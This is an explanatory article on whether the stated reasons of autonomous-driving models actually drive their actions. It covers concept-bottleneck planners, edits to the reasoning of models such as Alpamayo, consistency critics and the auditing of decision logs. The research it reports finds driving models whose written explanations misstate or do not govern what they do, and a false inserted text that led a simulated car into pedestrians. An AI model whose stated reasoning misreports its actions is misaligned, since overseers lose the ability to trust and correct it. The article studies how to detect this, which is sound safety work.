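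The result is the closest a learned planner comes to a table of costs. In our crosswalk example, an engineer might find that slowing scored better on collisions than keeping speed, and then see which features produced the difference. When Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed features associated with errors, the planners got better at avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. This is good evidence that the features influence the planners' choices.

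The names researchers give to a learned planner's features may be wrong. To name a feature, they look at the scenes in which it is most active or most influential and describe what those scenes have in common. If the scenes all show people waiting at crosswalks, the feature could represent the people, the stripes or the parked cars that are often nearby. An engineer could test whether it depends on the stripes by erasing them from the image and checking whether the feature remains active.

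Other researchers train a network to name a reason directly. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) describe a network that chooses among four actions, then feeds its choice into a module that selects from 21 reasons, such as "obstacle: person". They see this order as an advantage because a module needs the decision before it can explain it. But because the action comes first, switching the module off would leave it unchanged. They measure success by how often both the action and the reason match labels for the scene. This rewards the reason a human observer would give, so it tests plausibility. At our crosswalk, "obstacle: person" would score well even if the network had slowed for the van.

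### CW-Net: making the decision pass through concepts

CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, reverses this order so that the explanation comes before the action. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, published it in *Nature* in September 2026. They took an existing learned planner and inserted a concept layer, whose units stand for ideas people recognise, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". In simplified form, the planner then works in three steps:

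*z* = *f*(*x*)

*c* = *g*(*z*)

*s* = *h*(*c*)

Here *x* is the planner's input, *z* is the original network's internal summary of the scene, *c* is a list with one score per concept, and *s* contains the scores of the candidate trajectories. The original network *f* is frozen, so the new training leaves it unchanged. The concept layer *g* learns to match labels, using 130 million labelled examples according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The new parts also learn to copy the original planner's driving decisions.

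In CW-Net, the final step *h* takes only *c* as input, so the concepts are part of the causal chain that produces the trajectory scores. If two scenes produce the same concept scores, the planner must score the trajectories in the same way. None of the methods applied after the fact can offer this exact guarantee. An engineer can also test counterfactuals easily by setting one concept score to zero, leaving the others unchanged and recalculating *s*.

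Adding the concept layer seems to have little effect on driving quality. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and is one of CW-Net's developers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving capability differed by less than 1% between CW-Net and leading planning algorithms. Even with a small average difference, the planner may choose differently in some scenes with and without the layer, so an explanation from CW-Net strictly applies only to the version that contains it.

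### A traffic cone and a cyclist

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver and tested it on a private track. They used an early experimental planner with known gaps. In one test the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display had been showing "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data.

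Removing the cone was a counterfactual test on a real road, and it ruled out the driver's theory. The concept display then provided a better one, that the planner was acting as if a vehicle were there. A faithful explanation can contain a false statement about the road because it describes what the planner responded to. An engineer who learns this knows what to investigate next, while a passenger would see only a car making a mistake.

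In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The driver inferred that the planner had accounted for the cyclist, but then noticed that the score for "close to cyclist" was low and became more cautious. Later analysis, described in The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive cyclists as an input. The planner chose trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a separate backup braking system stopped the car each time.

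The explanation was useful because it gave the driver a reason to distrust a reassuring stop, but it did not show why the car stopped. The score would also have been low if the planner had received information about the cyclist but the concept layer had missed it. A log of safety overrides would have shown the cause directly.

CW-Net also seems to help people predict what a car will do. The published research includes an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another with 99 participants that compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The Rundown reports that predictions improved in both studies, including during surprising events in the larger one. This is only indirect evidence about what causes the car's actions, since a display that merely correlated with its behaviour could also help people predict it.

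### How faithful is CW-Net?

Tomov makes a strong claim of faithfulness: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test in the same article contradicts this, because the backup system braked the car. The claim can hold only for the planner's choice of trajectory, and a display in the car would have to show separately when something else had taken over.

Even for the planner, the guarantee covers the whole list of scores, not the concept that stands out on the display. Suppose *h* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. "Approaching stopped vehicle", with a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1, would contribute 0.09, while "close to cyclist", with a score of 0.3 and a weight of 2, would contribute 0.6. The stopped vehicle would be more prominent on the display, although the cyclist had more than six times as much influence.

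The labels can also be wrong about the scene. The Rundown notes that the validation results accompanying the published paper show errors in classifying concepts. Even a low error rate matters when what is being detected is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 scenes contain a nearby cyclist, and a concept layer detects 80% of them but also reports a cyclist in 3% of the other scenes. It would report a cyclist correctly 800 times and incorrectly 2,970 times, so a safety driver who saw the label would usually be seeing a false alarm.

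A subtler problem, which researchers call information leakage, is that a concept score can carry information unrelated to its label. De Santis, who works on models with concept layers, told MIT News that such a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of" because its training rewards performance. For example, the concept layer might give "close to cyclist" a score of 0.10 on a dry road and 0.12 on a wet one, and the final step might learn to slow the car at 0.12. The score would then cause the slowdown, as designed, but because of the wet road rather than a cyclist. Training the new planner to copy the old one encourages leakage, because the copy can be more accurate if the scores also carry information that the labels leave out.

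An engineer can look for leakage by rounding the scores to one decimal place and rerunning the planner. If its choices change a lot, they depended on small differences in the scores. But a slightly higher score could legitimately reflect a slightly closer cyclist, so the test can suggest leakage but not confirm it.

The list of concepts is also fixed in advance. If none of them covers a blocked view, CW-Net cannot report that the car slowed because the van hid the pavement. It would have to attribute the slowdown to another concept, and "approaching stopped vehicle" would be a likely choice. The passenger would accept that explanation because there is a stopped van. An engineer might accept it too, and would then wrongly predict what the car will do at the hedge.

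### CCW-Net: training for causes

Rountree and colleagues developed the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), published in November 2026, to make concept labels match their effects more closely. It also puts a concept layer on top of a frozen network, but each concept can be a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. The vector's length shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction can show in what form. A concept at zero adds nothing to the output.

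The network then trains with three causal aims in addition to accuracy. Sufficiency means that the concepts present in a scene should be enough to produce the right action. For example, if "view blocked" alone would produce braking at 2 m/s² and "crosswalk ahead" alone would produce 1 m/s², the two are sufficient when the right action is to brake at 3 m/s². Independence means that the effects of all the concepts should add up like this, with no extra effect from their interaction. Necessity, as Rountree and colleagues define it, means that a concept absent from the scene should have no effect. To train for it, the software replaces the absent concept's values with values typical of its presence and penalises any change in the action.

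To measure success, they find pairs of similar situations that differ in one concept, swap the concepts' values between them and measure how much the output changes. They then calculate how much of this influence comes from the concepts that are actually present. They do this for two control tasks. In the first, a simulated aircraft follows another, and two of four concepts are present at any time (for example "climb" and "lead pursuit"). The second is CarRacing, a simple top-down video game with three concepts: left, right and straight.

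| Network | Influence from present concepts, aircraft | Influence from present concepts, racing game | Error in copying the racing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| CCW-Net without the causal aims | 88.1% | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% | 0.0419 |

CW-Net identified the concepts correctly at least 90% of the time in both tasks, but its figures are what one would expect if each concept had the same influence whether or not it was present. Accurate labels therefore don't necessarily explain the action.

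This is a serious criticism of any display that shows only high-scoring concepts, but it does not refute CW-Net's basic guarantee. The absence of something can be a good reason to act. For example, a car keeps its speed partly because there is no stopped vehicle ahead, but the measure counts that influence against the network. Rountree and colleagues also trained these versions of CW-Net for an aircraft simulator and a game, so the percentages do not describe the planner in Motional's robotaxi.

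Most of the improvement in the table came from CCW-Net's architecture. The causal aims added 6.4 percentage points for the aircraft and 2.3 for the game, and the margins of error overlap in both cases. In the game, CCW-Net's error in copying the controls was 28 times CW-Net's, although both completed the track. Giving each concept 16 numbers instead of one cut the error to 0.0031, but the influence of the present concepts fell to 71.9%.

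In one of the additional experiments, a good test for leakage, the researchers added a placebo to the aircraft task, meaning a concept that should have no bearing on the action. Without the causal aims, 98.2% of the influence passed through the placebo. With them, the figure fell to 28.2%, a large improvement, though more than a quarter of the influence still passed through a meaningless label. In a version with a larger concept layer, the figure was 36.2%.

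Labelling mistakes also do harm that ordinary checks would miss. When 10% of the aircraft labels were wrong, the influence of the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of the concepts hardly changed. A company with many millions of labelled driving scenes could easily have a similar error rate.

The causal aims may not suit driving. An engineer who switches on "close to cyclist" in a scene without a cyclist would want the planner to slow down, because that would confirm what the concept does. Training for necessity penalises this response. Independence is a poor fit when either of two reasons is enough to make the car brake. If a car should brake at 3 m/s² for a red light, at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian and still at 3 m/s² for both, the combined effect is not the sum of the two, and a network trained to add them would have to brake too hard or misreport one of the reasons.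 The racing game cannot reveal this problem because it has no pedestrians or traffic lights, and only one of its three concepts is present at a time.

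## Does the reasoning that a driving model writes out cause its actions?

CW-Net's planner can use only the concept scores to rate its trajectories. A vision-language-action (VLA) model usually has no such bottleneck, so its written reasoning may be one of several influences on the trajectory or have no influence at all. A reader cannot tell which from the text.

Much of the evidence comes from Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of VLA models. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) lists Alpamayo 1.5 with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the newer Alpamayo 2 Super with 34 billion. The main experiments on faithfulness used Alpamayo 1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo R1, so their results may not hold for the larger model.

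### How Alpamayo produces text and a trajectory

The first of Alpamayo's two main parts is a language model that takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. Nvidia calls this text a chain of causation. As the model runs, it keeps a cache of the intermediate numbers it computes for every piece of image and every word.

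The second part, the action expert, produces the trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert draws on the whole cache at once, so it has access to the images, the motion, the prompt and the explanation. It starts from random noise, which it refines into 64 points that cover the next 6.4 seconds.

To train the action expert, the software mixes noise *ε* with the action *a* that a human driver took:

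*z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*

The network receives the mixture *z* and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the change that turns the noise into the human's action. If one number in the noise is 2, the matching number in the human's action is 10 and *t* is 0.25, the network receives 4 and should predict 8. The language model learns to reproduce the explanation written for that scene. Neither training objective requires the trajectory to depend on the explanation. If the images alone are enough to predict what the human did, the action expert can do perfectly in training without using the text.

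*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which tells the model to output its reasoning first and the trajectory second. The paper assumes that the trajectory then correctly reflects the reasoning, but this order only makes it possible for the reasoning to influence the trajectory.

Nvidia produces the labels partly by hand and partly automatically. For a short recorded drive, an annotator chooses the human driver's decision from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes, then writes down what caused it. The causes must have been visible before the decision, so that annotators don't explain a slowdown by something that happened after it.

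This procedure excludes vague and impossible explanations, but a label is still an annotator's reconstruction of why another person slowed down. At our crosswalk, an annotator who sees the pedestrian beside the van may write that the driver slowed for her, even if the driver never noticed her. Alpamayo learns to write what a careful observer would write, so its text is plausible whether or not it describes how the model chose its trajectory.

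For Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and training favours those that score well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lists three scores: one for the quality of the reasoning, one for its agreement with the action, and one for the trajectory, which covers closeness to the human's path, collisions and smoothness. The agreement score rewards the model for matching its text to its trajectory, but training can improve the match by changing either one.

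Nvidia researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) argue in *Lost in Fog* that when a model states its reasons, people can question, check and trust it in ways that an opaque planner does not allow. They have in mind engineers who certify software under ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when no component has failed. Nvidia has measured how well Alpamayo's text agrees with its actions, but has not published its method, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

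### Planners that do not receive the text

Other VLA models connect text and trajectory differently. The descriptions in the table come from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | How the reasoning can reach the trajectory |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA | The model writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with symbols that stand for movements |
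| Alpamayo | The action expert draws on the text, the images and the car's motion together |
| ORION | The planner receives a numerical summary from the language model, but not the text itself |
| OmniDrive | The reasoning does not reach the planner |

In OmniDrive, changing the text cannot change the action. Even an accurate text is only another interpretation of the scene and does not show how the planner chose the action. Tang and colleagues warn more generally that a text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

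Text can also be right when the trajectory is wrong, so an engineer who checks only the text can miss the error. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained its own driving models and then altered the written information that the models receive along with the images. In one scene, a model correctly wrote that the car should stay stopped because of a red light and pedestrians. After the alteration, it still wrote this, but its trajectory moved the car.

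### Editing the reasoning

Manalu's group tested AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models by editing their reasoning. The researchers took the text that a model had written for a scene, changed it and had the model produce a new trajectory, while the images and all other inputs stayed the same. They made five kinds of edit:

- *Delete* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.
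- *Swap* inserts a decision that the model wrote for another scene.
- *Mistake* uses a language model to change the decision, for example from nudging right to nudging left.
- *Negate* uses a template to contradict the decision, for example by stating that the path is clear and the car need not stop.

Rewording a text can shift the trajectory slightly even if the meaning stays the same, so the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If a contradictory text moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the changed meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. The researchers also blanked the cameras for comparison. The distances in the table are average displacement errors (ADE), in metres, between the new trajectory and the model's original one.

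| Model | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. For ORION, text that gave the wrong decision moved the trajectory no further than a paraphrase did. Both models seem to need some text in the usual place, but its content has little effect on where the car goes.

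Alpamayo 1.5 responded to each of the three changes of meaning 14 to 19% as strongly as it did to blank cameras. Manalu and colleagues regard this as weak coupling, but that judgement depends heavily on the comparison, because blanking the cameras removes everything the model can see of the road. The percentages are also not shares of the total influence, so the images do not necessarily account for the rest. At the last point of the trajectory, the *mistake* edit moved the car 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, more than half the width of a typical lane.

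The result for *delete* is harder to interpret. Removing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had almost exactly the same effect as rewording it, although contradicting it had a clear effect. This is probably because the text and the images usually support the same action, so the images are enough when the text is missing, just as the red light was enough without the pedestrian in Autoware's example. Contradicting the reasoning reveals an influence that deletion misses, but the text and the images seldom conflict on the road, where the model writes its text from the same images that the action expert uses. Neither edit therefore measures how much the text contributed to a particular drive.

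### Removing the object that the text mentions

In a second experiment, Manalu's group used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, including its shadow and reflections, and ran the whole model again. The new text never described the missing object as present or relevant. This is encouraging because it means the models based this part of their reasoning on the images.

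But the trajectory did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such cases but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

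A model's text can be faithful even if the text changes and the trajectory does not. Suppose a model at our crosswalk writes that it is slowing because of the pedestrian, and after she is removed, writes that it is slowing because the van hides the pavement. The same slowdown is right in both cases. But in the truck example, the two texts imply opposite movements, so at least one misdescribes the trajectory.

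### Does the car go in the stated direction?

The researchers examined unedited outputs in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, and checked on which side its trajectory ended. AutoVLA's text and trajectory matched in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected from a coin toss. The AutoVLA figure comes from different recordings, but on the recordings used for Alpamayo, AutoVLA's text and trajectory still matched in 66 of 74 cases.

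Curved roads could distort this comparison, because the test uses the sideways position of the trajectory's last point and the researchers do not report correcting for bends. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that stays in its lane for a distance *s* moves sideways by about *s*²/2*R*. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 71 metres in 6.4 seconds, so a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres takes it about 5 metres to the right. If the car also moves half a metre to the left around a parked car, as its text describes, the test counts this as a contradiction.

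The two kinds of model may also be describing different manoeuvres. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories ended a median of 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions, where the endpoint is a good guide to the manoeuvre. Several of Alpamayo's published examples are small nudges within the lane, after which the car can return to the middle of the lane before the trajectory ends.

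Bends less easily explain why Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories ended only 1 centimetre apart at the median. Left-hand and right-hand bends should roughly cancel out, so if the car moved half a metre to the stated side and stayed there, the gap should be about a metre. With 155 scenes, chance could hide a gap that small, but not a large one. The figures are good evidence that Alpamayo's stated direction is a poor guide to where the car will be in six seconds, and weaker evidence that the model does the opposite of what it writes. Measuring each trajectory from the centre line of the lane would help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

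AutoVLA's high score doesn't show that its text causes its actions either. The model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left can produce both text about turning left and a left turn. That would explain why AutoVLA's actions match its text so often but hardly change when the researchers swap in a decision from another scene.

### Five contradictory reasons for one drive

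Chembu's group reached a more negative conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. Their benchmark mostly tests whether models understand causes on the road. It divides visible things into those that affect the car now, those that could soon affect it, and those that are irrelevant. At our crosswalk, the parked van is in the first category, a pedestrian waiting on the pavement may be in the second, and a litter bin is in the third.

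Across 13 models, accuracy on 7,285 questions of this kind had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the trajectories (*r* = −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 predicted ordinary trajectories fairly well, with an average error of 1.31 metres over three seconds, but answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, which is worse than the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family on which Nvidia built Alpamayo, scored 70.6%.

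The researchers suspect that rewarding agreement between text and action caused much of this loss, because it ties the model's language to typical driving. They compared only three models trained with reinforcement learning and did not retrain any of them, so this is a hypothesis. If they are right, training a model to explain its usual actions consistently could make it worse at reasoning about unusual ones.

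When a model drives well but answers questions poorly, this suggests that language and planning are separate abilities, but it does not show whether the text influences the trajectory. To test that, the researchers took a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with five explanations that called for different actions: caution because of an approaching pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The model produced nearly identical trajectories for all five.

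The trajectories remained similar even when the researchers masked both the images and the car's past motion. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to respond to the text once they masked the images, and responded more strongly without the motion data. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo's reasoning is decorative. But they tested a single scene and judged the result by eye, so the test can show only that Alpamayo sometimes does not respond to its text, not that this is generally true.

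### A car that brakes for an invented pedestrian

*VLADriveBench*, by a team at Uber AV Labs, contains the strongest evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its driving. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning text and recalculated the cache that the action expert uses. As a check, they removed the original text and reinserted it the same way. This made no difference in any of 24 experiments, so the procedure itself did not alter the trajectories.

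On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by an average of 0.35 metres, and a text about a car ahead shortened it by 0.39 metres. A text instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These effects are small for a single planning step, since a car at the simulation's top speed covers 17 metres in two seconds. But they add up when the car follows the planned trajectories and the researchers replace the text at every step. After 5.9 seconds, the car had covered 20 metres less with the invented vehicle ahead, and 15 metres less with the invented pedestrian, than it otherwise would have.

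The influence can be dangerous. In another test, the researchers placed real obstacles in the simulation and repeatedly inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The model stopped every time when it used its own reasoning, but with the false statement it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the text can override the images when an obstacle is inconspicuous, but not when it dominates the view.

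The results for ORION show why agreement between text and actions is a poor substitute for such tests. ORION's text and actions agreed in at least 74% of cases in every type of scene, while Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13% in one. Part of Alpamayo's disagreement was only a matter of timing, because it kept writing that the car should slow down when the car was already crawling. For ORION, the researchers found a text that cut the car's planned travel distance by 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words of that text left the reduction almost unchanged, at 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" produced a reduction of 0.85 metres. ORION's text therefore affected the trajectory, but not through its meaning.

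### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it changed in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Replaced the decision with a different one | Up to 349 real driving events | The trajectory moved 14 to 19% as far as with blank cameras |
| Chembu and colleagues | Inserted five contradictory explanations | One real scene | No visible change |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Invented obstacles, or denied real ones | A few simulated roads | The car slowed for invented obstacles and hit real pedestrians |

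The first and third studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text and that Alpamayo R1 responds more weakly, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the connection between text and actions. The average effects of a single edit are similar in size, at 0.5 to 0.6 metres over a whole trajectory in one study and 0.35 to 0.39 metres after two seconds in the other. Manalu's group called the effect weak because they compared it with the effect of blanking the cameras, while the Uber team called it strong because it was consistent, went in the expected direction and accumulated over several seconds.

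Nvidia trained Alpamayo on recordings of real roads, so the simulator's images are unfamiliar to it and probably influence its actions less than real ones would. Nguyen's group therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits. Their empty roads also contained nothing that clearly contradicted the text. A visible green light at a real junction would give the action expert much stronger evidence against a text about a red one.

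That cannot fully explain the result from *CausalDriveBench*, because the text still had no effect after the researchers masked the images. A technical fault could explain it, since five contradictory explanations would produce five identical trajectories if the new words did not reach the cache that the action expert uses. The same test worked on OpenREAD, and there is no direct evidence of a fault. The researchers could rule one out by inserting a text that is known to move Alpamayo's trajectory. Until someone repeats the test on many scenes, its result deserves less weight than the other two.

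A model's text may be faithful in one scene and irrelevant in the next. Our crosswalk is a difficult case because the pedestrian is half hidden, and according to the simulator tests, the text is most likely to affect the car's speed when an obstacle is hard to see. The text could therefore cause a collision if it is wrong or prevent one if it is correct.

### When text and trajectory change together

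Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog, darkness or glare to camera recordings of 1,996 drives, without editing the model's written reasoning. They ran Alpamayo R1 on the original and altered versions. The reasoning changed in about a third of the comparisons. In those, the trajectory deviated 5.3 times as much as when the reasoning stayed the same (21.8 metres compared with 4.1).

These distances look large because they combine the deviations at all 64 points. If every point moves by the same distance *d*, the combined figure is √64 × *d*, or 8*d*, so 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. A combined deviation of 5 metres can mean as little as about 60 centimetres at each point, although the paper describes deviations above 5 metres as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed.

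A changed text is still a useful warning sign, given the ratio of 5.3. But the ratio does not show that the text moved the trajectory, because fog can affect each separately, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves call the link correlational. Darkness changed 39% of the texts but increased the average error by only 5 centimetres.

In a follow-up, *When and How Severely* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj found almost no correlation between how much the text changed and how far the trajectory moved (*r* = −0.03), which makes a direct influence of the wording look less likely. Depending on the type of action, 56 to 78% of the changed texts still named the same action. However, the measure of change was crude because it counted shared words. Replacing "left" with "right" would count as a small change even though it reverses the instruction, and a complete rewrite would count as a large one even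 if it kept the meaning.

*Lost in Fog* also tested Alpamayo R1 when it wrote almost nothing before producing a trajectory. The model's average distance from the human's path rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, and lane changes worsened most. Writing the text therefore seems to help the model drive, but the benefit might come from the extra computation, or from following the order of steps it learned in training, rather than from the reasons in the text.

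### Consistent reasoning and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, a model may drive better after writing out its reasoning, even if the reasons it states played no part in its actions.

The researchers first compared Alpamayo's outputs in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. Its trajectories often improved even when its written reasoning had not changed or had become worse, so better driving does not guarantee better explanations.

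They then set out what a faithful model would look like. It would first describe the scene, then justify a manoeuvre, then name the manoeuvre and finally produce the trajectory, with each step depending only on the one before. If an engineer changed "keep lane" to "turn right", the trajectory would have to turn right, however clearly the images showed a straight road. Checking this requires an intervention like those of Manalu's and Nguyen's groups, and the researchers consider such interventions impractical as a direct aim for training. They use five consistency conditions instead:

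- The description fits the scene.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The trajectory carries out the manoeuvre.
- The trajectory also fits the justification.

If *R* is 1 for a pair that is consistent and 0 for one that is not, the score for the whole output is the product of the five values:

*F* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × *R*₄ × *R*₅

A single inconsistency makes *F* zero. A model that is faithful in the strict sense always scores 1, because each step comes from the previous one. A low score therefore proves that the model is not strictly faithful, if the consistency judgments are correct.

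A score of 1 does not prove that the reasoning is faithful. Suppose a model at our crosswalk writes that a van hides part of the pavement, somebody might step out and the car should slow down. The trajectory slows the car, so all five conditions hold. But the action expert may have derived the slowdown from the images alone, in which case it would have produced the same trajectory from a different text. The text and the speeds would look the same whether or not the text caused the slowdown, so comparing them cannot show whether it did.

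Perfect faithfulness in this sense might also make a car drive worse. A text such as "yield to the pedestrian" does not give the stopping point to the nearest ten centimetres, so a planner that used only the text would lack information it needs. A more realistic aim would be for the text to determine the manoeuvre and the images to supply the distances. Even then, as the false "road is clear" text showed, a planner that follows its text will also follow the text's mistakes.

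### Training with a critic

Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio to make a model's outputs more consistent. Pinocchio is a smaller vision-language model that judges each of the five pairs. They trained it on judgments by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. They then trained versions of a driving model with different rewards and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

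| What the training rewarded | Distance from the human's path (ADE, metres) | Outputs with all five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectories | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Accurate trajectories that respond to swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate trajectories and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4% |

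Compared with training for accuracy alone, training with Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points but made the trajectories about 4% less accurate. The share of fully consistent outputs was also 4 points higher than with the best alternative. Nearly four in ten outputs still contained an inconsistency.

Gemini also judged the final results, so the training may partly have taught the model to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. The swapped-reasoning reward comes closest to directly rewarding a causal link between reasoning and action, yet consistency hardly changed. Either the reward failed to strengthen that link, or it did and the consistency measure cannot detect it.

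The researchers also edited dangers such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and counted how often a model's reasoning and trajectory both responded properly and were consistent with each other. The model trained with Pinocchio did so in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five scenes against three, so the difference could easily be chance. The low success rate of both models is better supported. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

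### Whose reasoning is in the log?

A large model may be too slow to drive a car. In the tests for *Lost in Fog*, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor, although the software was not optimised for speed. Nvidia offers Alpamayo partly for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a large model's outputs. Tang's survey describes several methods that use written reasoning in this way during training but produce a model that no longer needs it.

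If the student learns only the trajectories, it produces no text in the car. An engineer who wants an explanation might run the teacher on the recorded images afterwards. The teacher's text explains what the teacher would have done, but the student may have reached the same trajectory for another reason. At our crosswalk, the teacher might write that it is slowing because the van hides the pavement, while the student has only learned to slow down beside vans. The text would be sensible, and might even be faithful to the teacher's reasoning, but the engineer could not tell from it that the student might fail to slow down beside a hedge that also hides the pavement.

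A student model can also learn to write explanations by imitating the text of a teacher, which itself learned from annotators' accounts of human drivers. Even if the teacher's text influences the teacher's trajectory, the student's text may not influence its own, because the student can learn to copy the text and the trajectory separately. Pruning, which compresses a model by removing parts of the network, raises the same concern. Engineers would have to repeat the edits on the version that drives the car, since results from the large model do not apply to it.

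A third possibility is to run the large model in the car more slowly, alongside a fast planner. Its text may then describe a scene that has already changed. If the large model takes two seconds, the text that appears as the car brakes hard for a pedestrian may be based on images recorded before the pedestrian stepped off the kerb.

The teacher's text can still be useful as a hypothesis about why the student slowed down. If the reason given is that the van hid the pavement, an engineer can edit the van out of the recording and check whether the student still slows down. To keep the hypothesis separate from the evidence, the log needs to record which model wrote each explanation, when and from which images, and whether the planner received the text before choosing the trajectory.

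## How can a decision trace be audited?

A log can mislead even when every field is filled in. Suppose an outside auditor receives the trace of our crosswalk collision, which lists "pedestrian" as the reason for the first slowdown. The auditor has to answer four questions. Is the record complete and unaltered? Does the archived software make the recorded decision when given the recorded inputs? Does the stated reason match what the car did? Was slowing to 25 km/h acceptable?

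A trace can pass one of these checks and fail another. The log may be unaltered since the crash but still contain a false reason that the software recorded at the time. A rerun that reproduces the slowdown exactly would show only that the car would do the same again.

### Is the record complete?

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes three measures of completeness as part of TRACE, a framework for robot software. A robot that uses TRACE logs what its sensors detected, what it inferred from that, which actions it compared and what it did.

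Evidence traceability is the share of factors in a decision that can be traced to a sensor reading through a documented chain. Suppose four factors influenced how our car slowed down: the van, the hidden area beside it, the car's speed and the distance to the crosswalk. If the log links all of them except the hidden area to sensor data, the score is 75%.

Temporal continuity measures how much of a period the log covers:

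*TC* = 1 − (total length of gaps) / (length of the period)

A five-second log with a 0.2-second gap scores 96%, but if the gap runs from 3.0 to 3.2 seconds, the log is missing the first detection of the pedestrian.

Decision reconstructability is 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice, and 0 otherwise.

Temel tested TRACE on a simulated warehouse robot that made 500 decisions in five situations, such as a worker close by or a forklift on a collision course. The simulation introduced logging failures at fixed rates, including a cut-off stated reason in 2% of decisions and an unfinished analysis of what would have changed the choice in 2.5%. TRACE scored 98.6% for evidence traceability, 99.0% for temporal continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability.

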